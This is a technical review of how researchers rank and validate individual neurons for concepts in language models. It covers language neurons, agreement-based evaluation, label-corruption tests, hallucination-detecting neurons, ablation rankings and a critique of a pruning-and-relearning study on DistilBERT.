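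| | Target language turned up | Original language also turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference in averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Gurgurov and colleagues think adding works better because it preserves more of the information already in the activations. Even the best method failed almost half the time, and it was less reliable for languages that were probably rare in the training data. An output counted as a success if a program identified it as being in the right language, even if the answer was bad. When the researchers turned off the English neurons, the model sometimes switched to Spanish, French or Russian.

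*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate above 90% across 15 languages, but uses a much more lenient measure. An intervention counts as a success if it makes an answer in the target language even slightly more likely relative to the same answer in the original language. Between Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, the success rate was usually only around 50%.

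When they ablated the English neurons in Gemma-2-2B by setting them to zero, every answer shifted from Indonesian towards English, as if they had strengthened English. Setting the neurons to a low value, the 10th percentile, caused this shift only 10% of the time. Many of these neurons have slightly negative outputs when they aren't firing, so setting them to zero can raise their output. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) also argues that zero is not a reliable "off" value.

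### Choosing a language and being good at it

Amplification helped accuracy much less. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested six models on one set of knowledge questions and two sets of commonsense reasoning questions. Amplifying the neurons for the language of the questions changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. The change ranged from −7.2 to +0.5 points when they amplified another language's neurons.

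In translation, amplifying a language's neurons has much the same effect as naming the target language in the prompt, and it adds little when the prompt already names it. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B to translate English "into the target language" without naming it, amplifying the Indonesian neurons raised the BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100) from 1.1 to 25.0. When the prompt named Indonesian, amplification raised the score by only 2.2, from 21.3. Amplification sometimes made translations worse, as when Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 32.7 to 26.7 with Turkish named in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues had seen the same in Llama-2-7B, where forcing the German neurons cut the score from 32.8 to 24.4 when the model was already writing German.

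Forcing too many neurons also damages the text. Kojima and colleagues found that quality declined beyond 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, and the sentences eventually became incoherent.

Mondal and colleagues tested whether language neurons could help a model use what it had learned in one language when working in another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then adjusted the target language's neurons while testing the models in that language. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, setting LAPE's neurons to their averages changed Llama's accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On questions about a Chinese passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. Further training only the language neurons was no better than training random ones.

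Gurgurov and colleagues report better results, with improvements of up to 10–20% on translation, question answering and other tasks, though many changes were close to zero. The improvements came mostly from using the target language's own neurons or those of a related language. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their wider range of languages, to adding activations instead of replacing them, and to testing without training on the task. The studies differ in all three ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Neither study gives much reason to expect a large gain in a model's ability to reason in a language.

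### Two rankings in 17 models

Most of these studies use one score on a few models. The audit *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models from five families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. It used 44 matched sentences in each language, 32 to choose the neurons and 12 to test them.

The main ranking multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the activation changes. The product estimates how much setting the neuron to zero would change the loss. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.15. The second neuron is much less active but probably matters more. The other ranking takes a neuron's highest activation in each sentence and uses the difference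 between the two languages.

Wu and colleagues then set the top neurons to zero and tested whether the loss rose significantly more on the chosen language than on the other:

| Ranking | Models | Chinese neurons specific | English neurons specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Difference in activation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Under each ranking, most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than the other. Whether Chinese neurons are easier to isolate than English ones depends on the ranking. The asymmetry disappears in these counts, though Wu and colleagues describe it as reversing.

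In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the supposed English neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 4.2 more than on English, and removing the supposed Chinese neurons raised it by 8.8 more. One possible reason is that any damage harms the model's Chinese more than its English. If this general effect were 6.5 and the effect specific to the chosen language were 2.3, then subtracting the other language's loss increase from the chosen language's would give 2.3 + 6.5 = 8.8 for the Chinese neurons and 2.3 − 6.5 = −4.2 for the English ones, which matches the results. Adding the two differences cancels the general effect. With the main ranking, this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence for language-specific neurons than either difference alone.

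The audit lists the choice of ranking and the small sample as confounds, and suggests repeating the test with more sentences and replacing activations with their averages instead of zero. The gradient ranking also has an advantage because it estimates the same change in loss that the test measures, although the test uses new sentences.

### Why language is an easy concept

Language is more convenient to study than most concepts. The text needs no manual labeling, because every page of French Wikipedia is already marked as French. There is also enough of it to measure firing rates on 100 million tokens, whereas Suau and colleagues had at most 1,000 sentences per concept. Nearly every token in a French text counts as French, so averaging over a passage loses less information than it would for place names.

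The effect of an intervention is just as easy to measure. The loss on French text shows whether the model has become worse at French, the other languages serve as controls, and a program can identify the language of the model's output. Adding languages therefore takes little extra work, and *CLaS-Bench* (2026) applies LAPE to 32 of them. Programming languages have similar advantages, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses LAPE to find neurons for them in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

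Labeling texts by language doesn't establish what a neuron responds to. Mondal and colleagues point out that LAPE depends on which languages the researcher compares. A neuron that fires on both Spanish and Portuguese looks specific to Spanish if the data contains no Portuguese. Texts in different languages can also differ in subject, which is a reason to use translations of the same sentences, as several of these studies do.

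The writing system is harder to separate from the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text in Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and ran LAPE again. The neurons selected before and after conversion typically had an IoU below 0.3, even though the words were the same and a neuron for Hindi should have been selected both times. The new set also had almost no overlap with the English one. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less, with an IoU often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

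The larger models tested could translate the converted text fairly well, so a failure to understand it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Automatic conversion may still produce spellings that people rarely use. LAPE also compares languages, so a neuron's score can change when the text in any of them changes. Script can't explain everything either, because LAPE finds different neurons for French and Spanish, which share an alphabet.

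Ablation doesn't settle the question. Verma and colleagues removed the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling, and perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its original value. Removing random neurons raised it to 1.06 times. A model that could no longer process Devanagari, the script normally used for Hindi, would also do badly on that test.

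## Comparing rankings when no correct answer is known

Two scores can rank different neurons highest for the same concept, and there is no list of correct neurons to show which ranking is better. Fan and colleagues explain that nobody can write such a list because one neuron may respond to several concepts, many neurons may share one concept, and different sets of neurons may represent it equally well. If the activations of neurons 12 and 40 always rise and fall together, a list that includes only neuron 12 is no more correct than one that includes only neuron 40. Anyone labelling neurons by hand would also have to start again for every concept and every model.

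The usual substitute is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the top-ranked neurons, which, as Antverg and Belinkov showed, depends on the classifier as well as the neurons. These are the accuracies that Fan and colleagues measured for parts of speech in BERT:

| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe | 95% | 98% |
| Lasso probe | 93% | 96% |
| Mean difference (Probeless) | 92% | 96% |
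| IoU | 91% | 95% |
| Chance | 81% | 92% |

With 100 neurons, even a random choice does well, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the test also favours rankings taken from probes. The ridge ranking fits that conclusion, but the lasso ranking beats the mean difference by only one point with 30 neurons and ties with it at 100.

### Letting the methods vote

Fan and colleagues instead evaluated six rankings by comparing each with the others, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative. Two use direct statistics, the mean difference and IoU computed over words instead of image regions. Three use the weights of a linear probe trained with a lasso penalty, a ridge penalty or an elastic net, which combines the two. The last is the Gaussian method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.

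Their first measure, AvgOverlap, is the average IoU between one method's top neurons and those of each other method:

$$o(a,b) = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}, \qquad \mathrm{AvgOverlap}_a = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{b \neq a} o(a,b)$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of top neurons from method $a$, and $M$ is the number of methods. Suppose three methods each pick four neurons:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
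|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7 | 12 | 30 | 41 |
| Lasso probe | 12 | 7 | 30 | 55 |
| IoU | 90 | 41 | 7 | 18 |

The mean difference and the lasso probe share three neurons out of five, for an overlap of 0.60. The mean difference and IoU share two out of six, or 0.33. The AvgOverlap of the mean difference is therefore (0.60 + 0.33)/2, or 0.47.

AvgOverlap ignores the order within each list. The second measure, NeuronVote, gives a neuron more points for a higher place. It adds up the points from the other methods and compares the highest-scoring neurons with the list under test. To score the mean difference, we give four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. Neuron 7 gets three points from the lasso probe and two from IoU, neurons 12 and 90 get four each, and neuron 41 gets three. These four neurons have the highest totals, and the mean difference picked three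 of them. The two lists contain five different neurons in all, so the mean difference has a NeuronVote of 3/5, or 0.60.

Fan and colleagues applied both measures to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using the top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12. The averages for parts of speech in BERT were:

| | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
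| Lasso probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Random lists scored at chance level, and every method scored higher. The ridge ranking had the highest classifier accuracy but came fifth on NeuronVote. The mean difference had the highest NeuronVote in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer for parts of speech, and in six of nine for three categories of word meaning.

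The rankings differed most in the last layer. In BERT, the elastic-net probe's NeuronVote fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while the mean difference's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. Such correlations affect a lasso penalty more than a difference in means, because lasso selects arbitrarily among near-duplicate neurons. The ridge probe spreads weight across these neurons and came second in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, which is consistent with this explanation.

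### When agreement is misleading

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed, and three of these six are the same linear classifier with different penalties. The lasso and elastic-net rankings overlapped by up to 64%. The mean-difference ranking overlapped with lasso by up to 55% and with elastic net by up to 66%, so much of its support comes from two methods that produce largely similar rankings. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result, and recommend including methods that are as different as possible. But methods of the same type do not always agree. The ridge ranking overlapped with each of the others by at most 29%, and the mean-difference ranking overlapped with IoU by at most 30%.

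A case study in the same paper shows how a new method can score higher by resembling an existing one. MeanSelect, which divides the mean difference by a neuron's range, had a NeuronVote of 0.476 in layer 6 of BERT. Fan and colleagues present this score as a reason for confidence in MeanSelect, but MeanSelect overlapped most with the mean difference, the method it is based on.

A good list can also score low in the vote because it differs from the others. The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's probing tests, but it comes last here, perhaps because it tends to skip duplicates that the other methods list together. We can't tell from the vote whether its neurons are poor or less redundant.

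Even unrelated methods can share an error, because they all use the same labelled words. In English text, nearly all proper nouns start with a capital letter and few other words do. A neuron that responds to capital letters would therefore have a large mean difference, a high IoU and a large probe weight for proper nouns. All six methods could rank it first, and their agreement would not show whether it responds to proper nouns themselves or just to capital letters. Only different data, such as lower-case text, would reveal the mistake.

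### Testing a score with wrong labels

One can also test a score without comparing rankings, by damaging a concept's labels on purpose and checking whether the score falls, as it should. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied two such tests to 18 scores. The missing labels test removes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, like describing a neuron for pets as a neuron for dogs. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad, like describing the same neuron as a neuron for animals.

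Whether it does depends heavily on how rare the concept is. Take 10,000 images, ten of which show pets, and a neuron that outputs 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest:

| Labels | Mean difference | AUROC | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing (5) | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten extra (20) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing half of the concept's labels leaves the neuron's average activation on the labelled images at 1. The five unlabelled pets join the 9,990 other images and raise the average there only to 0.0005. The mean difference hardly changes, although half of the images that activate the neuron are now unlabelled.

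Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match their concepts perfectly. They counted how often a score fell by more than 0.001 of its range, and required this for more than 90% of neurons in every test. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Verdict |
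|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Share of top activations showing the concept | 99% | 0% | Fail |

Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and a version of average precision that uses the concept's labels to predict whether the neuron fires. The version Suau and colleagues used for expert units instead uses the neuron to predict the labels. It missed the 90% mark only on simulated neurons, because some concepts were present in half of all inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels for such a concept marks every input as positive, which gives any neuron an average precision of 1.

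Human raters who look only at a neuron's top-activating examples, as in Network Dissection, are measuring the metric in the last row of the table. They would give a perfect score to the label "animals" for a neuron that responds only to pets. Correlation also failed when half of the test inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, because choosing inputs this way brings back the same bias.

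These tests keep the neuron fixed and change the concept, whereas a ranking keeps the concept fixed and compares neurons. The mean difference has the same weakness in both cases. Suppose five of the ten pets are dogs, and one neuron outputs 1 on dogs only while another outputs 1 on all pets. For the concept "dog", their mean differences are 1 and 0.9995, and the pet neuron would rank first if its activations were 1% larger. Their IoU scores are 1 and 0.5. This is a problem for someone who wants neurons that respond only to dogs, but less of a problem for someone who wants every neuron that responds to dogs.

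The correct answers are known for the last layer of a classifier, where training assigns each neuron a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept, mostly for neurons of this kind, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the mean difference 0.70 and the Suau version of average precision 0.69. Ranking all pairs in one list puts average precision at a disadvantage because its chance level depends on how common each concept is, which doesn't matter when ranking neurons for a single concept. Differences in scale between neurons distort the mean difference in both kinds of ranking.

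So the mean difference does best in the vote but fails a sanity check that IoU passes. Both can be true because a score can agree with other methods about which neurons respond to a concept even if it doesn't depend on what else those neurons respond to.

### Five checks on "hallucination neurons"

Neither approach tests whether other short lists of neurons would also have worked. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons could be used to detect when a language model was making up an answer, and to influence related behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model, one of them adapted for medicine. Each has 348,160 hidden units.

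The researchers had the model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a lasso-penalized probe on each unit's contribution to its layer's output. The units that kept a non-zero weight were the "hallucination neurons". In the standard Gemma model, nine units detected wrong answers to general trivia with an AUROC of 0.81. Eight units reached 0.97 on biomedical questions, and four reached only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

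Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. The results below are for the standard model:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the neurons have near-duplicates outside the set? | More than about 30% correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 19 of 22 neurons do |
| Does resampling the training data give the same set? | Average IoU below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
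| Does a ridge penalty give the same set? | Less than 50% in common | 0% to 25% |
| Does suppressing them do more than suppressing random neurons from the same layers? | No clear difference | A small difference |
| Do other datasets and models give the same set? | Little or no overlap | Four, one and zero neurons shared between pairs of datasets |

The probe trained on trivia still detected hallucinations well on biomedical questions, reaching an AUROC of 0.87 without retraining. The search probe reached 0.81 on the same questions, even though the sets of neurons for search and biomedical questions did not overlap. The signal is therefore real, but many different neurons carry it. A lasso probe may keep one neuron on one sample and its near-duplicate on the next, and the two resulting probes work equally well, so neither identifies a unique hallucination neuron.

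The trivia and biomedical sets still shared four neurons, and three of the trivia neurons also appeared in the medical model's biomedical set. Either overlap would almost never occur by chance in sets this small. Cavus and colleagues suggest that these neurons belong to a partly shared mechanism, and propose removing them one at a time to test this.

The resampling threshold, an IoU of 0.7, is very strict for sets of four neurons. Two sets that differ in one neuron share three of five distinct neurons, so their IoU is only 0.6. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as guidelines rather than principled limits. The large number of near-duplicates is stronger evidence against a unique location than the resampling result.

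The evidence from suppression is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On trivia, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%. More than half of the drop might therefore have happened with any neurons from those layers. The significance test compares suppression with no intervention, so it doesn't establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

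Most of the checks would also work for a direct score. Instead of the ridge comparison, we would compare two scores, such as the mean difference and average precision. The mean difference ranks duplicate neurons close together, but the list's cutoff can still fall between them.

### Ranking by effect instead of activation

All these scores measure what a neuron's activations reveal about a concept. Another option is to remove each neuron and rank by what changes. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, did this for GPT-2 Large with a list of words that represent the concept, such as "he", "father" and "king". The score of hidden unit $j$ in layer $l$ is the total change in the log-probability of those words when the unit is off:

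$$E_{l,j} = \sum_{t \in T} \left|\log p_{\text{without}}(t) - \log p_{\text{with}}(t)\right|$$

If removing a unit halves the probability of "he" and doesn't change the probabilities of the other words, the unit scores ln 2, or 0.69. A unit whose removal doubles the probability of "he" gets the same score, so units that suppress the concept rank alongside units that promote it.

Removing every unit on every example would be slow, so Kavuri and colleagues average the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences about the concept and feed the average into the first layer as if it were a single word. They also convert each layer's output into word probabilities, skipping the later layers. These shortcuts greatly reduce the computation, but the first layer does not normally receive such a vector, and the score leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

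For gender, they ranked units by their effect on masculine words minus their effect on feminine ones, or the reverse. They then tested whether the model favoured the right gender after reading short biographies:

| Units removed | Correct on men | Correct on women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Top 11 for men | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| Top 11 for women | 96.5% | 2.9% |

The effects are large and specific, and two opposite predictions came true. But the ranking selects units that change the probabilities of gendered words, and the test compares those same probabilities. The test confirms that the shortcut finds units that actually affect the full model's choice of these words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents gender more broadly.

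Their test on hate speech is much less convincing. After they removed the top ten units, the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to about 1 in 190,000, which is worse than a random guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Damage this severe could mean that the units matter for predicting any text, and Kavuri and colleagues report no test on ordinary sentences. The ten sentences also came from the 2,000 used to find the units.

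### When the two kinds of ranking disagree

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared a ranking by effect with a statistical ranking of the same neurons. Five models read a record containing a website's name and IP address and had to copy one of the two. The study defined a neuron as one dimension of an attention head's output, and ranked only neurons in heads that had already passed several tests of importance.

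The ranking by effect scored each neuron by how much setting it to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. The statistical ranking used information gain, which sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information or a sum. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the more common kind in each bin makes up three-quarters of it, 0.81 bits remain, so the gain is 0.19 bits. If each bin contains only one kind, the gain is 1 bit.

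Kadir and colleagues also trained a simple detector on the top neuron from the ranking by effect, and tested it without retraining on network records from another source:

| Model | Top neurons of the two rankings | AUROC, original data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
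| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings chose the same neuron in only one model. In Qwen3-8B they had to agree on the head, because only one head had passed the earlier tests. Part of the disagreement may arise because the statistical ranking used an easy contrast. The sums came without a record, so a neuron that only detects whether a record is present would get a perfect score.

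Agreement did not guarantee a reliable neuron either. In Qwen3.5-4B, both rankings selected the same neuron, which was perfect on the original data but barely better than chance on the new data. Detectors that used all the dimensions of the selected heads had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the new data in every model.

A larger comparison favours effect over activation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B that work together. They picked the five top-scoring units in each layer for each prompt, then grouped units that often appeared together. A group explained a prompt if removing it changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all other hidden units in the same layers did not. They tried eight scores on a million prompts,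 including these:

| Score used to pick units | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.5% to 2.7% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

Activation times gradient, which Wu and colleagues also used to rank language neurons, estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero. Picking units by activation alone did no better than shuffling the members of the groups found with the best score. None of the three activation scores compares prompts that contain a concept with prompts that don't. A unit with the same high activation on every prompt would score well on two of them, although its mean difference for any concept is zero. The third measures how far an activation is from the unit's average, so this unit would not score well on it. The result is therefore strong evidence against ranking by raw activation, but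 much weaker evidence against ranking by mean difference.

Ranking by removal has a blind spot of its own, which one of these groups illustrates. It consists of six units in six layers that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues removed nearly all the other hidden units in those layers and tried every combination of the six. They measured the change in the prediction by its KL divergence from the original, which is 0 if nothing changes:

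| Units kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six units has almost no effect, even if it is the one that recovers most of the behaviour by itself. A ranking by the effect of single removals could therefore put all six near the bottom, although the model depends on them as a group. The search could still find them because it keeps the top five units in every layer, however low their scores. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

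## Checking a ranking by hand: location neurons in DistilBERT

The most obvious way to check a ranking is to look at what activates some of its neurons. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* for a ranking of neurons that respond to place names. They wanted to know whether a language model can relearn a concept after losing the neurons for it, so their conclusions depend on the ranking having found those neurons. They read the top tokens of six neurons, and also removed neurons to see what the model lost.

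### From ranks to saliency scores

Their main model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers. A neuron here is one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer, also counts, so there are 7 × 768 = 5,376 neurons.

Lo and colleagues trained the model for three epochs (passes through the data) to find the names of people, places, organisations and other things in news articles. They then used the NeuroX toolkit to rank every neuron by the difference in its mean activation between tokens labelled as locations and all other tokens. The labels came from BERT ConceptNet, a collection of sentences with a concept label on each token.

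Concept saliency converts ranks into scores that are easier to compare. The ordered list is split into groups of 100 neurons, and every neuron in a group gets the same score, from 1.0 for the top group down towards 0 for the last. DistilBERT has 54 groups, so the score drops by about 0.019 from one group to the next. The neurons ranked 1st and 100th both score 1.0, and the neuron ranked 1,050th scores about 0.81.

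The score reflects the order of the neurons but not the size of their response. If the neurons ranked 1st, 100th and 101st have mean differences of 3.0, 0.80 and 0.79, the first two get the same score and the third gets a different one. Also, 100 neurons always get a saliency of 1.0, even in a model where no neuron responds to places.

### Pruning and relearning

Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of the ranking by setting the neurons' weights to zero. DistilBERT's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 on names of all kinds. It recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and 0.928 after eight. When they ranked the neurons again, layer 4 had the largest share of the top half, at 20%. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share, at 22%. Neurons that scored high for places after retraining had often responded to similar words before.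 For example, one neuron in layer 5 kept "Bronze" and "Egyptian" among its top tokens and added "Maltese" and "Malaysian". In an early version of the paper, Lo and colleagues wrote that this demonstrates that neurons can blend old and new concepts, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it suggests this.

The recovery in F1 is clear evidence that the model relearned the task. The move to earlier layers is harder to interpret, because saliency ranks neurons relative to one another. If the pruned neurons stayed at zero, they would have no mean difference and would drop to the bottom of the new ranking. The surviving neurons would then fill the top half without having learned anything. A neuron that ranked 2,689th before pruning could rank first afterwards with the same activations. The last layer lost the most neurons, so its share would shrink for the same reason.

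### Six neurons and their top tokens

To verify that saliency measures how strongly a neuron captures a concept, Lo and colleagues compared the scores of six neurons with their "highest activating tokens". The neurons' index numbers place one in each layer. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts the tokens that start with a capital letter:

| Layer | Saliency | Top tokens | Capitalised |
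|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | aftermath, depiction, motto, constellation, kissing | 0 |
| 3 | 0.526 | mash, vandalized, Dortmund, denim, Kitty | 2 |
| 4 | 0.678 | y, Relief, Charitable, Program, Haag | 4 |
| 2 | 0.716 | rail, Chef, Sometimes, aspects, understanding | 2 |
| 5 | 0.810 | Lithuanian, Australian, Gothic, Malaysian, Doctor | 5 |
| 6 | 1.000 | Outback, Burger, Fords, Alignment, Universe | 5 |

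The highest-scoring neurons are less clearly related to location than Lo and colleagues say. The neuron with a saliency of 0.810 has three nationalities in its list, which are at least close to places. The neuron with a saliency of 1.000 has "Outback" and four words that have little to do with places. "Dortmund", the clearest place name in the table, belongs to a neuron near the middle of the ranking.

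The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. There are several possible explanations, all of them inferences from how the method works.

One is how the tokens were selected. Lo and colleagues used NeuroX for this step too, and its source code measures how many standard deviations each activation is from the neuron's average, ignoring whether it is above or below. It then averages these distances over all occurrences of a word. A word with an unusually low activation can therefore top the list, which makes "highest activating" a misleading name. A word that occurs once also counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times.

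Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It outputs about 2 on every place name, 6 on the only occurrence of "Burger" and −5 on the only occurrence of "Alignment". "Burger" and "Alignment" come first in its list, with distances of 6 and 5, followed by the place names at about 2. The neuron still responds consistently to places, and its mean difference of about 2 could be the largest in the model.

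The ranking also ignores the sign, so a top neuron's list might mix places from the low end of its range with unrelated words from the high end. The list doesn't show which end each word came from.

The contrast between places and all other tokens may also be too broad to exclude neurons that respond to names in general. In the table, saliency tracks the number of capitalised tokens more closely than the number of places. Six neurons are too few to settle the question, but Lo and colleagues had just trained the model to pick out names of every kind, so such neurons would not be surprising. Ranking the neurons by how strongly they distinguish places from the names of people and organisations would test this.

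The lists from the retrained model fit better. Lo and colleagues give the top tokens for five of its most salient neurons after two epochs, and most are place names or parts of them, including "Ghana", "Normandy", "Delhi", "Manitoba" and "Cornwall". Before pruning, the same neurons had lists such as "M20, Laws, Nafta, Flight, WTO". This is good evidence that some neurons began responding to place names during retraining. It is weaker evidence that the response to place names moved to earlier layers, because four of the five neurons are in the last layer and the other is in layer 5, judging by their index numbers.

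### Random neurons did more damage

Lo and colleagues also treat the fall in F1 after pruning as proof that they removed the neurons most important for recognising names. Testing that claim requires a comparison with random neurons, which they made only in DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2. These are the F1 scores:

| Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
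| Top half for places | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Removing random neurons lowered F1 by 0.224, more than four times the 0.049 drop from removing the top-ranked ones. Lo and colleagues write that they expected this, since random neurons are unlikely to capture concepts that the task needs. But if so, removing random neurons should have lowered F1 less.

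The result is strong evidence that the ranking did not find the most important neurons in DistilGPT2. The neurons it picked may still respond to places, since a neuron can encode information that the model hardly uses.

The embedding layer may account for part of the difference. It contains at most 1% of DistilGPT2's top-ranked neurons, so pruning by rank removes at most about 27 of its 768 neurons. Pruning a random half of the model's neurons would remove about 384 of them, and any damage there affects the input to every later layer. A fairer comparison would remove as many random neurons from each layer as the ranking does.

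DistilGPT2 also ended up better than it started, with an F1 of 0.507 after eight epochs. Lo and colleagues suggest that relearning may improve performance. A simpler explanation is that three epochs of training were too few, and that the unpruned model would also have improved with eight more.

For DistilBERT there is no random baseline, so we can't tell whether a fall to 0.034 is unusual. Setting any half of a network's neurons to zero might cause a collapse. The damage also wasn't specific to places. In one run, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 on place names and from 0.936 to 0.028 on names of all kinds. When Lo and colleagues pruned the top half for people's names instead, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.020 on people and from 0.938 to 0.037 on all names. They don't report how well the model recognised people after losing its place neurons, or places after losing its people neurons. Tang and colleagues'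 table for language neurons includes this kind of comparison, which made their result convincing.

A few unusual coordinates could also produce a collapse followed by a quick recovery. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two coordinates in BERT with very large values in many layers. Disabling both throughout a model already trained for a task lowered its scores by 9 to 44 points, while disabling random pairs changed them by at most about one point. When they disabled the two coordinates before training on the task, scores fell by at most 3 points, so the model could learn to do without them.

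Coordinates with large values can easily have large mean differences, so some may have been in the half that Lo and colleagues pruned. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't test DistilBERT, but *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that DistilBERT lost only 19% of its performance on average when each decision came from a simple rule applied to one such coordinate. The pruning is therefore worth repeating with these coordinates left in place.

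Lo and colleagues also repeated their experiments with a ranking from a linear probe, and the results changed by less than 1%. This is limited evidence that the two rankings agree, because even two random halves of the network would share about half of their neurons. Comparing the top 100 neurons in each ranking would be more informative.

### Activation scale and the pattern across layers

Lo and colleagues found more of the top-ranked neurons in later layers and took this as a sign that later layers represent more complex concepts. But NeuroX doesn't correct for a neuron's scale, so neurons in a layer with larger activations will tend to rank higher even if they are no better at identifying places.

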